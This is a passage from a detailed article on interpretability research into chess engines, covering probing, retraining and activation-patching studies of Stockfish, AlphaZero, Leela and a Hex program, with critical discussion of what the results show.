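| Kg1, Ra3, Ne4; pawns b2, d5, g5, h6 | Kg8, Rb8, Rd7; pawns d4, d6, f4, g6, h7 | Black by 3 | Black | White |
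| Kg6; pawns g2, h6 | Kc7; pawn b3 | White by 1 | White | Black |
| Kc1, Qb2, Rd1; pawns b3, d6, f5, g4, h4 | Kh7, Qa3, Ra8; pawns f7, g7, h6 | White by 2 | Black | White, slightly |
| Kg1, Qb2, Re1, Rf1, Bb5, Ng5; pawns a4, f4, g2, h3 | Kc8, Qd6, Rf8, Rg8, Bb7, Na5; pawns a7, b6, d5, e6, f5, g6, h7 | Black by 3 | White | Black, slightly |

In the first position, White's knight can go to f6, where it gives check and attacks the rook on d7. After Black moves the king, the knight takes the rook. In the second position, it is Black's turn, and each side needs two moves to promote a pawn. Black promotes first, giving check from b1, so White has to answer the check instead of promoting. In both positions, the network's evaluation, made without any search, favored the side with less material.

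A single clipped sum could detect the fork. In the list around Black's king, the features for a White knight on e4 and a Black rook on d7 both specify that the king is on g8, so a sum that rises above zero only when both features are on would respond to all three pieces. Nobody has traced the calculation in this position, so this is only one way it could work. The 1,024 sums per list are also too few for every possible fork to have its own, so the network would have to combine sums that each respond to many patterns.

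The other two positions involve attacks on the king. In both, the classical evaluation favors the attacker, mainly because of king safety, while the network slightly favors the defender, which the authors consider correct. These examples are less convincing than the fork and the promotion because the defender is ahead in material, so counting the pieces would also have favored the defender. The network may therefore have avoided the classical evaluation's mistake without assessing the attack.

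All four positions also come from a search for disagreements, and the paper doesn't report how often the classical evaluation was right in such cases. The positions show some things the network can detect, but not how reliably it detects them.

The low figures for king safety can be explained in two ways. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, the network clearly understands king safety and has found a better way of evaluating it than the classical formula. Alternatively, the network may be fairly poor at judging attacks, and the search may compensate by playing them out. A low R² fits both explanations, since it measures only agreement with the classical formula. A better test would define danger to the king by its consequences, for example by whether a deep search finds a forced checkmate within ten moves. If a probe could predict this from the network much better than it predicts the classical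 formula's score, the result would support Pálsson and Björnsson's interpretation. They did not run such a test.

### AlphaZero, layer by layer

Researchers have probed AlphaZero's network at many layers and stages of training, so it offers a comparison with Stockfish's. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines a version with 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers, or 256 for every square. This version learned only by playing against itself, without human games or scores from Stockfish's classical evaluation. Its agreement with human concepts therefore can't come from that evaluation. Some of the agreement between Stockfish's two evaluations may, because Stockfish's first networks learned from scores that the classical evaluation had helped to produce.

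McGrath and colleagues used the concepts in Stockfish 8's evaluation along with 116 of their own, such as whether one side can capture the other's queen. For each concept, they trained a separate linear probe at every block and at many points during the network's million steps of training. They typically fitted the probes to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. As a control, they trained probes on the network's input, so that comparing the results would show what the network's processing adds. They also trained probes to predict random numbers assigned to the positions, to check that the probes couldn't fit just anything.

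Early in training, the total score of Stockfish 8's evaluation could hardly be read from the network after ten blocks. This began to improve substantially only after 16,000 steps, and R² was above 0.75 from step 64,000 onwards. Many other concepts started to become more readable around step 32,000. A second training run gave very similar results.

Some concepts, such as whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, became more readable all the way through the network. Possible captures became more readable over the first several blocks, partly because each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares. Each block has two such layers, so information about a bishop on a1 needs about four blocks to reach h8.

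Other concepts were easiest to read early in the network and became much harder to read in later blocks. These included threats, imbalance and Stockfish's version of material, which depends partly on where the pieces stand. The simple difference in the number of pieces, however, became easier to read in later blocks. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses the concepts that became harder to read in an intermediate calculation and then discards them, or stores them in a form that a linear probe can't read. A layer can't add information about a position that wasn't in the input, but it can put information into a form that a simple probe can read. They illustrate the difference with a picture whose pixels have been scrambled, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to interpret.

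Their most useful result for the king safety question came from listing the positions where the probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish 8's score. In all 12 of the listed positions where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for the capture, because quiescence search will play it out. AlphaZero's search has no such stage, so its network has to account for the capture itself. The probe's apparent errors therefore reflected a real difference between the two evaluations. This was the first combination of concept, block and training step they tried, so they didn't select it for the result. The low figures for king safety in Stockfish's network might have a similar explanation, and listing that probe's largest errors would be a quick way to look for one.

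McGrath and colleagues also used a combination of human concepts to approximate the output of AlphaZero's value head at different stages of training. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. Piece values approached the usual ones after 128,000 steps.

Before seeing any of these measurements, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik examined 100 games between each pair of successive versions of AlphaZero. He thought the main improvement from step 32,000 to step 64,000 was in king safety in imbalanced positions, and that the version at step 128,000 was even better at judging which attacks would succeed. King safety therefore appears both in the fit to the network's scores and in Kramnik's judgement of the games, although the games also involved search.

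The two studies differ on where a network's tactical ability comes from. AlphaZero's network learns to predict the moves its search favors, and McGrath and colleagues think this leads it to anticipate the consequences of moves. Pálsson and Björnsson reply that Stockfish's network detects forks without a policy head to predict moves, so a network can learn tactics from position scores alone. However, those scores came from searches, which would normally have found any forks, so both networks were trained to anticipate search results.

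AlphaZero has never been released, but *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* reports similar results from repeating the method on large open-source chess networks. The same limits apply. McGrath and colleagues point out that no R² threshold determines whether a network represents a concept. A successful probe may also be detecting something that only tends to occur with the concept.

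### Concepts in a searchless transformer

The concepts in these two studies come mostly from formulas. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) instead used expert labels from a suite of 1,500 test positions. It probed the searchless transformer of Ruoss and colleagues for six strategic concepts, including the knight outpost, a knight on a strong advanced square that enemy pawns can't easily attack. The probes had to tell positions with a given label from positions without it, and guessing would be right about half the time.

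For the clearer concepts, the best type of probe was right about 80–85% of the time at layers 2 and 5. Accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess in a human way and the later layers in an increasingly "alien" way.

The decline resembles that of threats and imbalance in AlphaZero, and it may have the same harmless cause. The last layers only need the information still used to calculate a move's score. If the network has already used the fact that a knight has an outpost, that fact doesn't have to stay in readable form. Human concepts don't always fade, since threats of checkmate became more readable towards the end of AlphaZero's network.

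The high accuracy in the early layers is hard to interpret too. Layer 2 is close to the raw description of the board, and the study did not probe the input for comparison, so part of the 85% may come straight from the placement of the pieces. The labels may also have limited the accuracy at every layer. A position labelled for its open files can also contain a knight outpost, and a probe that detected the outpost would be marked wrong.

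Lomasov and colleagues then tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces on the back rank, which makes memorised openings useless. Players rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of the best type of probe after training on ordinary chess.

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% |
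| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20% and take it as evidence that the model relies on memorised patterns. In their own results, the drop is 4 to 11 percentage points for this type of probe and 1 to 12 for the other two. Even on Chess960, accuracy stays well above chance.

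The drop may also be due to the probe rather than the network. A probe fitted to ordinary positions can pick up on details that usually accompany an outpost in ordinary chess, and these may be missing in Chess960 even if the network represents outposts equally well in both. To test this, Lomasov and colleagues trained new probes on Chess960 positions. The new probes reached 66–76% accuracy, mostly no better than the old ones. But they were trained on only 240 positions, with 1,024 numbers for each, so their low accuracy may reflect a lack of data.

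## Testing whether the engine uses the concepts that probes find

Even an accurate probe may detect information that has no effect on the network's output. For example, Stockfish's network needs the pawns' positions to judge the pawn structure. Any internal activity that preserves those positions also lets a probe count the pawns on dark squares, even if the count makes no difference to the evaluation.

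Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with a network that had to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted a c somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The c was useless for the task, but a probe could detect from the network's activity whether a string contained one, with an accuracy well above chance. When they made the network smaller, it did the task just as well but the probe became less accurate, so smaller networks seem to carry less information that the task doesn't require.

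They found the same with real sentences. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of other sentences 78–83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and probes of networks trained on mixed tenses did hardly better. Much of this accuracy came from ready-made word representations that the networks started with. Without them it fell to 61–63%, but it was still about the same whether or not the tense had varied in training.

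The concepts that *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* found in Stockfish's network may therefore have no effect on its evaluations. To find out, researchers have to remove a concept and see what changes. One way is to alter the activity of a trained network. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) used probes to do this to a transformer that generates chess moves, in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. But Pálsson and Björnsson point out that removing a concept with a probe can leave part of it behind and destroy other information the network needs. In their 2024 study, they kept the concept out of the training data instead.

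### Retraining Stockfish without a concept

They trained a normal network for Stockfish 15.1 from scratch, using the developers' training program and positions generated by Leela. Then they trained six more networks, each on data with one concept removed. The program replaced any position containing that concept with another, so the batches stayed the same size. According to Pálsson, each network took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics card.

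The researchers chose concepts that occur in a minority of positions, so removing the positions that contain a concept always shrank the training set by less than 14%. Each concept also had to be one that can disappear again during a game, so that they wouldn't remove whole types of endgame from the training data.

Each retrained version then played the normal one 3,000 times at each of the depths 14, 15 and 16, or 9,000 games in all.

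| Missing concept | Positions skipped in training | Score against the normal version | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | Only one side has a queen | 45.51% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair | Only one side has two bishops | 46.91% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair | Only one side has two rooks | 48.33% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair | Only one side has two knights | 48.57% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | Each side has one bishop, on different colours | 49.04% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
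| Dark-square pawns | Exactly five pawns are on dark squares | 49.74% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives a check on the first row:

400 × log₁₀(0.5449 / 0.4551) ≈ 31.3.

This is close to the reported 31.6, and the other five rows agree to within about 0.2. The margins are probably 95% intervals rather than standard errors, because the standard error of a score over 9,000 games can't exceed 0.53 percentage points, and the margin on the queen's 45.51% is 0.54. If so, the results aren't precise enough to establish a difference between the rook pair and the knight pair, or any loss from the pawn pattern.

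Pálsson and Björnsson invented the pawn pattern to be irrelevant, so it works as a control. Its result suggests that skipping some positions in training does little harm in itself. The order of the other concepts mostly agrees with chess books. They rate two bishops highly, because together they cover both colours of square, and rate two knights much lower.

The error margins account only for chance in the game results. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can also differ a little in strength, and the study apparently has only one network per concept. The starting weights could explain a difference of 5 Elo, but probably not one of 20.

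### What the retrained networks still knew

An engine that didn't value a queen above a pawn would give its queen away and lose far more than 31.6 Elo. Pálsson and Björnsson estimated piece values from the retrained network's evaluations, using the same kind of weighted sum as in their earlier study, and found that the queen's value had dropped by only about half a pawn.

The network could have learned the rest from the remaining positions, which included some with two queens against one and presumably some where a queen was about to be lost and the score already reflected the loss. The 31.6 Elo is therefore the strength lost by training without positions where only one side has a queen, which is much less than the engine would lose if the network had not learned what a queen is worth.

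Retraining without the bishop-pair positions also made the network undervalue a second bishop, and retraining without the knight-pair positions made it overvalue a second knight. We would expect both errors if the network valued the second piece the same as the first. Two bishops are worth more than twice one bishop because they complement each other, while two knights don't gain in this way. These specific errors make it more likely that the Elo losses come from the missing concepts than from general damage to the network.

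Removing the rook-pair positions hardly changed the value of a second rook, but the engine still lost 11.7 Elo. Some of that loss must come from the network not learning something else from those positions, such as how two rooks work together on an open file.

### Does a better reading mean a more important concept?

Pálsson and Björnsson then trained probes on a million positions from human games on Lichess to see whether the most readable concepts were also the most important, as measured by Elo loss. They used a linear probe, a set of decision trees and a small neural network with two hidden layers. Queen advantage was the easiest concept to read and the pawn pattern the hardest. The bishop pair and the knight pair were almost equally readable, but losing the bishop pair lowered Elo about twice as much as losing the knight pair.

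They measured the overall relationship with the correlation

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x is a probe result for a concept, y is the concept's Elo loss, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. They tried three versions of x. One was the probe's accuracy on the normal network. Another was the drop in accuracy when they probed the network trained without the concept. The third was the probe's lead over the same type of probe on an untrained network with random weights.

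| Probe | Accuracy | Drop after retraining | Lead over untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The drop after retraining correlates best with importance, plausibly because it cancels out whatever a probe can get from the placement of the pieces without the network having learned anything about the concept. Queen advantage and the bishop pair became clearly harder to read after retraining, while the less important concepts stayed about as readable as before. Evidently those concepts could be read without the network having trained on them, as with tense in the language experiment.

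These correlations are very uncertain, though, because they are based on only six concepts. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.73, and from about 0.43 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92. The second measure's higher correlation could be due to chance.

Pálsson and Björnsson also tried to predict each concept's Elo loss from a line fitted to the other five. With accuracy alone, the predictions were off by 8.8 to 9.8 Elo on average, depending on the probe. That is only slightly better than always guessing the average loss of the other five concepts, which would be off by 10.2. With the drop after retraining, the error was 3.7 Elo for the neural network probe and 5.7 to 5.8 for the others.

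The drawback of the better measure is that it requires a retrained network, and anyone who has one can just play the matches. The two quantities also aren't independent, since both come from that network. If its training went badly, the concept might be harder to read and the engine might be weaker, for reasons unrelated to the missing positions.

### What a linear probe can miss

A probe can also fail to find information that is there. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Theirs took a position as 768 on/off inputs, one for each kind of piece on each square, compressed it to 32 numbers, and reconstructed it from those numbers alone with 99.7% accuracy. Any fact that a probe can read from the reconstruction must therefore also be present in the 32 numbers.

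The researchers tracked two facts during training: whether White has a queen, and whether White's queen is on d1. In the reconstruction, both facts became easier to read or were already perfectly readable. But the linear probe's accuracy on the 32 numbers peaked and then fell. Judging by the linear probe, the network was losing information about the queen, although it was getting better at passing that information on. The neural network probe followed the true trend much more closely.

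A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose the narrow layer stores the queen's square as a single number x from 0 for a1 to 63 for h8, so that d1 is 3. A linear probe can separate high numbers from low ones, but it can't pick out 3 while rejecting both 2 and 4. With clipping, which sets negative numbers to 0, three terms are enough:

clip(x − 2) − 2 × clip(x − 3) + clip(x − 4).

The result is 1 for d1 and 0 for every other square.

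The small layers of Stockfish's network are about as narrow as the middle of this autoencoder, so if a linear probe failed to find a concept there, that would be only weak evidence that the concept is missing. The 2023 study applied linear probes to the much wider first layer, where information is less compressed, but its low figures for threats and king safety may still understate what the network contains.

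A stronger probe brings back the opposite risk, that the probe itself works out the concept from the placement of the pieces. Pálsson calls probes "merely tools we don't yet fully know how to interpret".

### Limits of the matches

Skipping positions in training removes more than the intended concept. The network trained without queen-advantage positions also had no training examples of a queen against two rooks or three minor pieces, or of a lone queen attacking an exposed king, so its 31.6 Elo loss includes the effect of all these gaps. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that they may have removed other valuable concepts too.

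The Elo loss also depends on how often a concept comes up. An engine whose network badly misevaluates a rare type of position could lose almost no Elo over 9,000 games. One could measure the loss when the concept matters by starting the games from positions that already contain it.

The search makes the numbers even harder to interpret. At depth 14 to 16, it may find consequences that the network's evaluation misses. If the network slightly undervalues a queen, the search can still find a line in which the queen wins a rook. But the search can also spread the network's errors. From a position where both sides have a queen, it will reach many positions where only one does, and evaluation errors there can affect the choice of move long before any queen is captured.

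Leela is an example of how much a search can hide. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) compares two versions of the engine that differ only in whether the move probabilities come from the network's last layer or the one before it. The comparison uses 8,648 puzzles that the network solves at some earlier layer but gets wrong in its final output. The table gives the percentage of these puzzles in which each version played the correct first move.

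| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.0 | 53.7 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| Layer before | 43.7 | 75.3 | 86.4 | 94.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 |

The last layer scores zero without search because Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles that it fails without search. The important result is that the gap between the two versions shrinks from 43.7 percentage points to 0.2. Someone who tested them only with 2,048 positions would conclude that they were practically the same.

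These are tactical puzzles, which a few moves of search can solve. The advantage of two bishops may take 40 moves to show, well beyond a search to depth 16. Search may therefore make up for missing knowledge about queens better than for missing knowledge about bishops, in which case Pálsson and Björnsson's table understates the queen's lead.

Playing the matches again at depth 1 and then at several greater depths would help to separate the effect of the search. The same seven networks would play, with each retrained version facing the normal one. As the depth increases, the losses should shrink if the search compensates for the missing knowledge, or grow if it mainly spreads errors.

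Quiescence search would still correct some mistakes about captures, but without it both versions might blunder too often for a subtle weakness to show, so it would be best to play the match both with and without it. The engine tends to repeat its moves at a fixed depth, so the games would need thousands of different openings. Games between weak players end in fewer draws, which makes the results noisier. In the worst case, with no draws, the match would need about 36,000 games for error margins as narrow as those in the 2024 study, though games at depth 1 are very quick.

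Draws would also complicate the comparison between depths, because they become more common as the engine searches deeper. The developers' measure based on pairs of games would therefore be useful alongside Elo.

### Recognising a concept and acting on it in Hex

Another way to test whether an engine uses a concept is to set up positions that only a player who acts on the concept will win. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) did this with an AlphaZero-style program for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling the cells of a board, 9 by 9 in this study, and each tries to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. Pieces never move, and a game can't end in a draw.

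The simplest of their nine concepts is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour can be connected through either of two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other, so the pieces are effectively connected already. Other concepts concern cells to avoid, such as "dead" cells, which can't affect the result whichever player fills them.

Lovering and colleagues tested each concept in two ways. First, they trained linear probes on 2,500 boards per concept and compared them with control probes trained on boards whose cells had all been shuffled in the same way. The shuffled boards contain the same information but no meaningful shapes, so the difference in accuracy measures how much easier it is to read the real shapes from the network. Second, to test behaviour, they built 100 boards per concept on which one reply wins and every other reply loses.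 In the bridge test, the opponent plays into one of the bridge's two cells, and the program has to answer in the other.

Lovering and colleagues repeated both tests at 21 stages of training. By the end, the program used all the concepts that help to connect pieces. The search began to pass the behavioural tests before the network's policy head did and before the probes began to improve. They conclude that the search discovers the concepts and the network learns them later, as it is trained to predict the search's choices.

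"Discovers" overstates this. A search can pass the bridge test by trying the moves and finding that all but one lose, without representing a bridge anywhere. But the result does show that, at least early in training, correct behaviour from an engine with a search is poor evidence about its network.

Dead cells were harder for probes to detect than most of the other concepts, and even at the end of training the program filled a dead cell in 25% of the tests. It may recognise these cells and fill them anyway, because it learns only from wins and losses and so has no reason to avoid a wasted move in a game that is already decided.

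Lovering and colleagues didn't test whether failing to recognise a concept on a particular board leads to a mistake on that board. In each of their behavioural tests, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so a program could pass many of them by learning to block such chains. However, the results of the program they tested differed somewhat between concepts.

Stockfish's network doesn't choose moves, so a similar test would have to compare its evaluations. One could select positions where a player can recapture in two ways, only one of which keeps the bishop pair, and where a very deep search scores that recapture clearly higher. If the normal network gave the higher score to the position with both bishops and the retrained one didn't, the difference would come from the networks alone, since neither evaluation involves search.

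## Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A slightly smaller version of the Leela network described here has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on Lichess, playing without search. It solves puzzles in which the point of the first move appears only a few plies later. Either it computes something about those later moves in its single pass, or it has learned that certain moves tend to work in similar-looking positions. Researchers have investigated this in Leela's network because they can match its activity to squares of the board.

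Leela's network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input item, called a token. Each square has its own list of 768 numbers, which 15 layers update in turn. Researchers can therefore change the numbers for h4 and leave those for the other 63 squares alone. They can't do this in Stockfish's network, because its first layer adds up the contributions of all the pieces, and none of the resulting sums belongs to a single square.

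The squares exchange information through attention. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every ordered pair of squares, which sets how much the first square takes from the second. That makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head and about 1.5 million in the whole network. After the last layer, the policy head scores a move from square i to square j as

score(i → j) = s_i · t_j,

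where the list s_i comes from the final numbers at i, and t_j from those at j. Anything the network has computed about later moves can affect this score only if it reaches one of these two squares.

### One puzzle, square by square

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tests whether the squares of later moves affect the network's choice of the first. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known principal variation. They count every ply as a move, so the "third move" is the player's second. They dropped any puzzle in which a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%. The large network had to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the tiny one had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was predictable. This left about 22,500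 puzzles, or 2.5%. Many are sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the reply lands on the square of the first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% before the filtering.

For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose an alteration that ruined the winning move according to the large network but hardly changed the tiny network's output, so the test targets what only the large network detects. They then used activation patching, copying the numbers at one square, in one layer, from a run on the altered board into a run on the original.

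In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the king on h8. Black must capture the knight with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The altered board differs on h6, presumably by an extra pawn that would block the rook's check.

| Square | Role | Where patching it has the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| h6 | The altered square | Early layers |
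| h4 | Target of the third move | Middle layers |
| g6 | Target of the first move | Late layers |

The first and last rows are unsurprising, since h6 is the only square whose numbers differ between the two boards at the start, and the policy head reads the knight's move partly from g6 at the end. The middle row is surprising because the numbers at h4, an empty square that no piece will reach for another three plies, determine halfway through the network whether it chooses or rejects the knight sacrifice.

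The same pattern appears in the averages. The effects are in log odds,

ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. As a control, Jenner and colleagues found the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged only 0.55, although each was the largest of about 61.

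The target square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" leaves the reason uncertain, but suggests that the replies in these puzzles are too obvious, or that hiding a good reply from the network wouldn't make the first move look any worse.

### Cutting one link and reading the third move

Much of the information that moves from h4 to g6 seems to pass through one attention head. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest attention weight is the one that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square.

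They then ablated that weight alone, setting it to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to take a 50% probability down to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. The effect is large for one number out of 1.5 million, but only in a minority of puzzles, and it depends heavily on the sacrifices. Where the reply lands on a different square from the first move, zeroing the other 4,095 weights lowers the odds of the correct move more than zeroing this one.

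Other heads follow the movements of the pieces. By inspecting examples, the researchers found 22 heads that mostly link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, a rook head could carry information from h4 up the file to h8, even though the rook is still on d4. To test whether the network uses these heads to work out the effects of the third move, the researchers took the heads for the piece making that move and cut the links leading out of the move's target square. They kept the link to the square where the piece currently stands, so the network could still take the move itself into account. In 60% of the puzzles with lines longer than three plies, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the heads for other pieces, or the links from a random square, had little effect.

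The third experiment was a probe modelled on L12H12. Given the target of the first move, t₁, it scores every square y as a possible target of the third move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c.

Here h_y is the list of numbers at y, and U, V and c are learned. The probe picks the square with the highest score. On puzzles left out of its training, it was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. So most of the probe's accuracy must come from what the network learned in training. But the 92% applies only to puzzles that the network solves and whose lines are nearly forced. In a comment on the paper, Jenner says that these mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of the network's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

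### How far ahead, and along how many lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz extends the experiments to the fifth and seventh plies, the player's third and fourth moves. Cruz labels the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, giving each new square the next number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the reply lands on the same square as the first move and the player's next move lands elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle all three squares differ, and in a 122 puzzle the player captures the piece that has just made the reply.

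Patching the third move's square has the largest effect in puzzles of type 112, a smaller effect in type 123 and the smallest in type 122. The effect of patching the fifth move's square follows the same order, with the type determined by the fifth move and the two moves before it.

| Type | Moves 3 to 5 | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | Another sacrifice, then a move elsewhere | Strong |
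| 11234 | Three different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The player captures the piece that made the fourth move | Barely visible |

L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth and seventh moves in some types of puzzle. This is some evidence for a reusable mechanism, since the same head responds to the same pattern of squares at different points in a line. However, in two of the five-move types, the head doesn't do what Cruz's rule predicts. It also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in the rest.

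The evidence for the seventh move is thin. Patching its square has a small effect in most types of puzzle, and in the type that Cruz examined with a probe, the probe did only slightly better than it did on a random network. The paper describes the network as processing information up to seven moves ahead, and the seventh move as probably near the network's limit. I think the third move is well supported, the fifth is supported for some kinds of position, and the seventh is marginal.

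Probes can also predict the opponent's moves, usually with high accuracy, although patching the squares of those moves has little effect. They predict the fourth move, which is the opponent's, less accurately than the fifth, which is the player's, so accuracy doesn't always fall as moves get further ahead.

A search has to consider more than one line. To find out whether the network represents alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gives each of two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30%. Both had to lead to predictable lines, with different squares for all the player's moves and no checkmate in the main line. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified, and the types shown in the paper contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

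Patching the square of B's third move often made the network more likely to choose A, and the other way round. Cruz takes this as evidence that it considers several lines of play. The result does suggest that the network represents the continuations of both moves at once. It doesn't show that the network compares them before the very last step, because the policy head turns scores into probabilities by

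p_A = e^a / (e^a + e^b + …),

where a and b are the scores of the two moves. Anything that lowers b raises p_A automatically. L12H12 also seems to handle the two lines separately, with hardly any links from one to the other. Two independent calculations, each answering "does this move work?", would produce the same result.

### Reading a move from every layer

These experiments mostly used puzzles that the network solves. In a paper first posted in August 2025, Sandmann and colleagues study how the network's choice of move develops from layer to layer, including when its final choice is wrong. They use the logit lens, which takes the network's activity after a given layer, skips the later layers and applies the policy head directly to get a full set of move probabilities. Because Leela's network also rescales its activity after every step, they keep the rescaling from the later layers and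 zero out everything else those layers add.

They then let the layers play against one another, with 400 games for each pair. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Read after | Input | 0 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Strength hardly improves between layers 5 and 11, and then the last three layers add 1,151 Elo, 60% of the total gain. The jump begins at about the depth where information from the third move's square reaches the first move's square. That may be a coincidence, since many other things could change in the same layers. Replaying the tournament with the links that carry this information cut would show how much of the jump depends on them.

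The ratings of the earlier layers may be too low, because the policy head was trained only on the last layer's output. An earlier layer could contain a good move in a form that the head can't use. Researchers sometimes correct for this by training a translator for each layer, but the translator is trained to reproduce the final output, so it would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to find.

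One of the solved puzzles uses the same idea as the knight sacrifice on g6, with the colours reversed. Black plays a knight to g3 with check, White's h-pawn has to capture it, and Black's rook gives mate on h6.

| Read after | Knight to g3 | Most likely move |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 6.5% | Queen to f2, 24.0% |
| Layer 5 | 15.2% | Rook takes e5, 24.5% |
| Layer 6 | 26.7% | Knight to g3 |
| Layer 9 | 19.0% | Queen to g1, check, 49.0% |
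| Layer 11 | 39.1% | Knight to g3 |
| Layer 12 | 28.0% | Rook to h6, 51.7% |
| Layer 13 | 49.2% | Knight to g3 |
| Last layer | 87.5% | Knight to g3 |

Across the layers, the network's top move shifts from captures to a queen check that loses the queen, and settles on the sacrifice only late. Sandmann and colleagues describe the rook move at layer 12 as a positional idea, possibly pinning the h-pawn. But it is also the move that gives mate two plies later. If the network stores a future move on its target square, as the patching suggests, the policy head might well treat it as a move to play now. This is a guess from one puzzle. One could test it by counting how often a middle layer's top move is the third move of the solution in puzzles where that move is already legal.

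### Solutions that the last layers drop

Sandmann and colleagues call the 8,648 puzzles from the search comparison above "forgotten" because an earlier layer solves them but the final output doesn't. They otherwise chose the puzzles with the same filters as the look-ahead study. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played.

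In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten moves, the solution involves a sacrifice, and 76.9% of the correct first moves are checks. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. Almost half of the lines end in checkmate, about half of those in two moves. However, in 97.0% of the puzzles, the value head scores the position after the correct move higher than the position after the network's choice.

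With 15 layers that often disagree, some layer will sometimes find the right move by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Cutting the one link in L12H12 still lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and in 61.6% of them it had a larger effect than cutting all the head's other links. In one mate in two, it reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Luck wouldn't produce these signals, although they are somewhat weaker than on solved puzzles.

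The network still solves 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles after the last layer's attention step. The only step left in that layer works on each square separately, so it can't bring in information from elsewhere on the board, such as a defender that refutes the sacrifice. It seems to displace the solution by reweighing information that has already arrived.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe moves. To measure such preferences, they used the scoring terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation. For a term c, a layer's preference is the average change in c over all legal moves, weighted by the layer's probabilities:

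Σ p(m) × (c after m − c before m).

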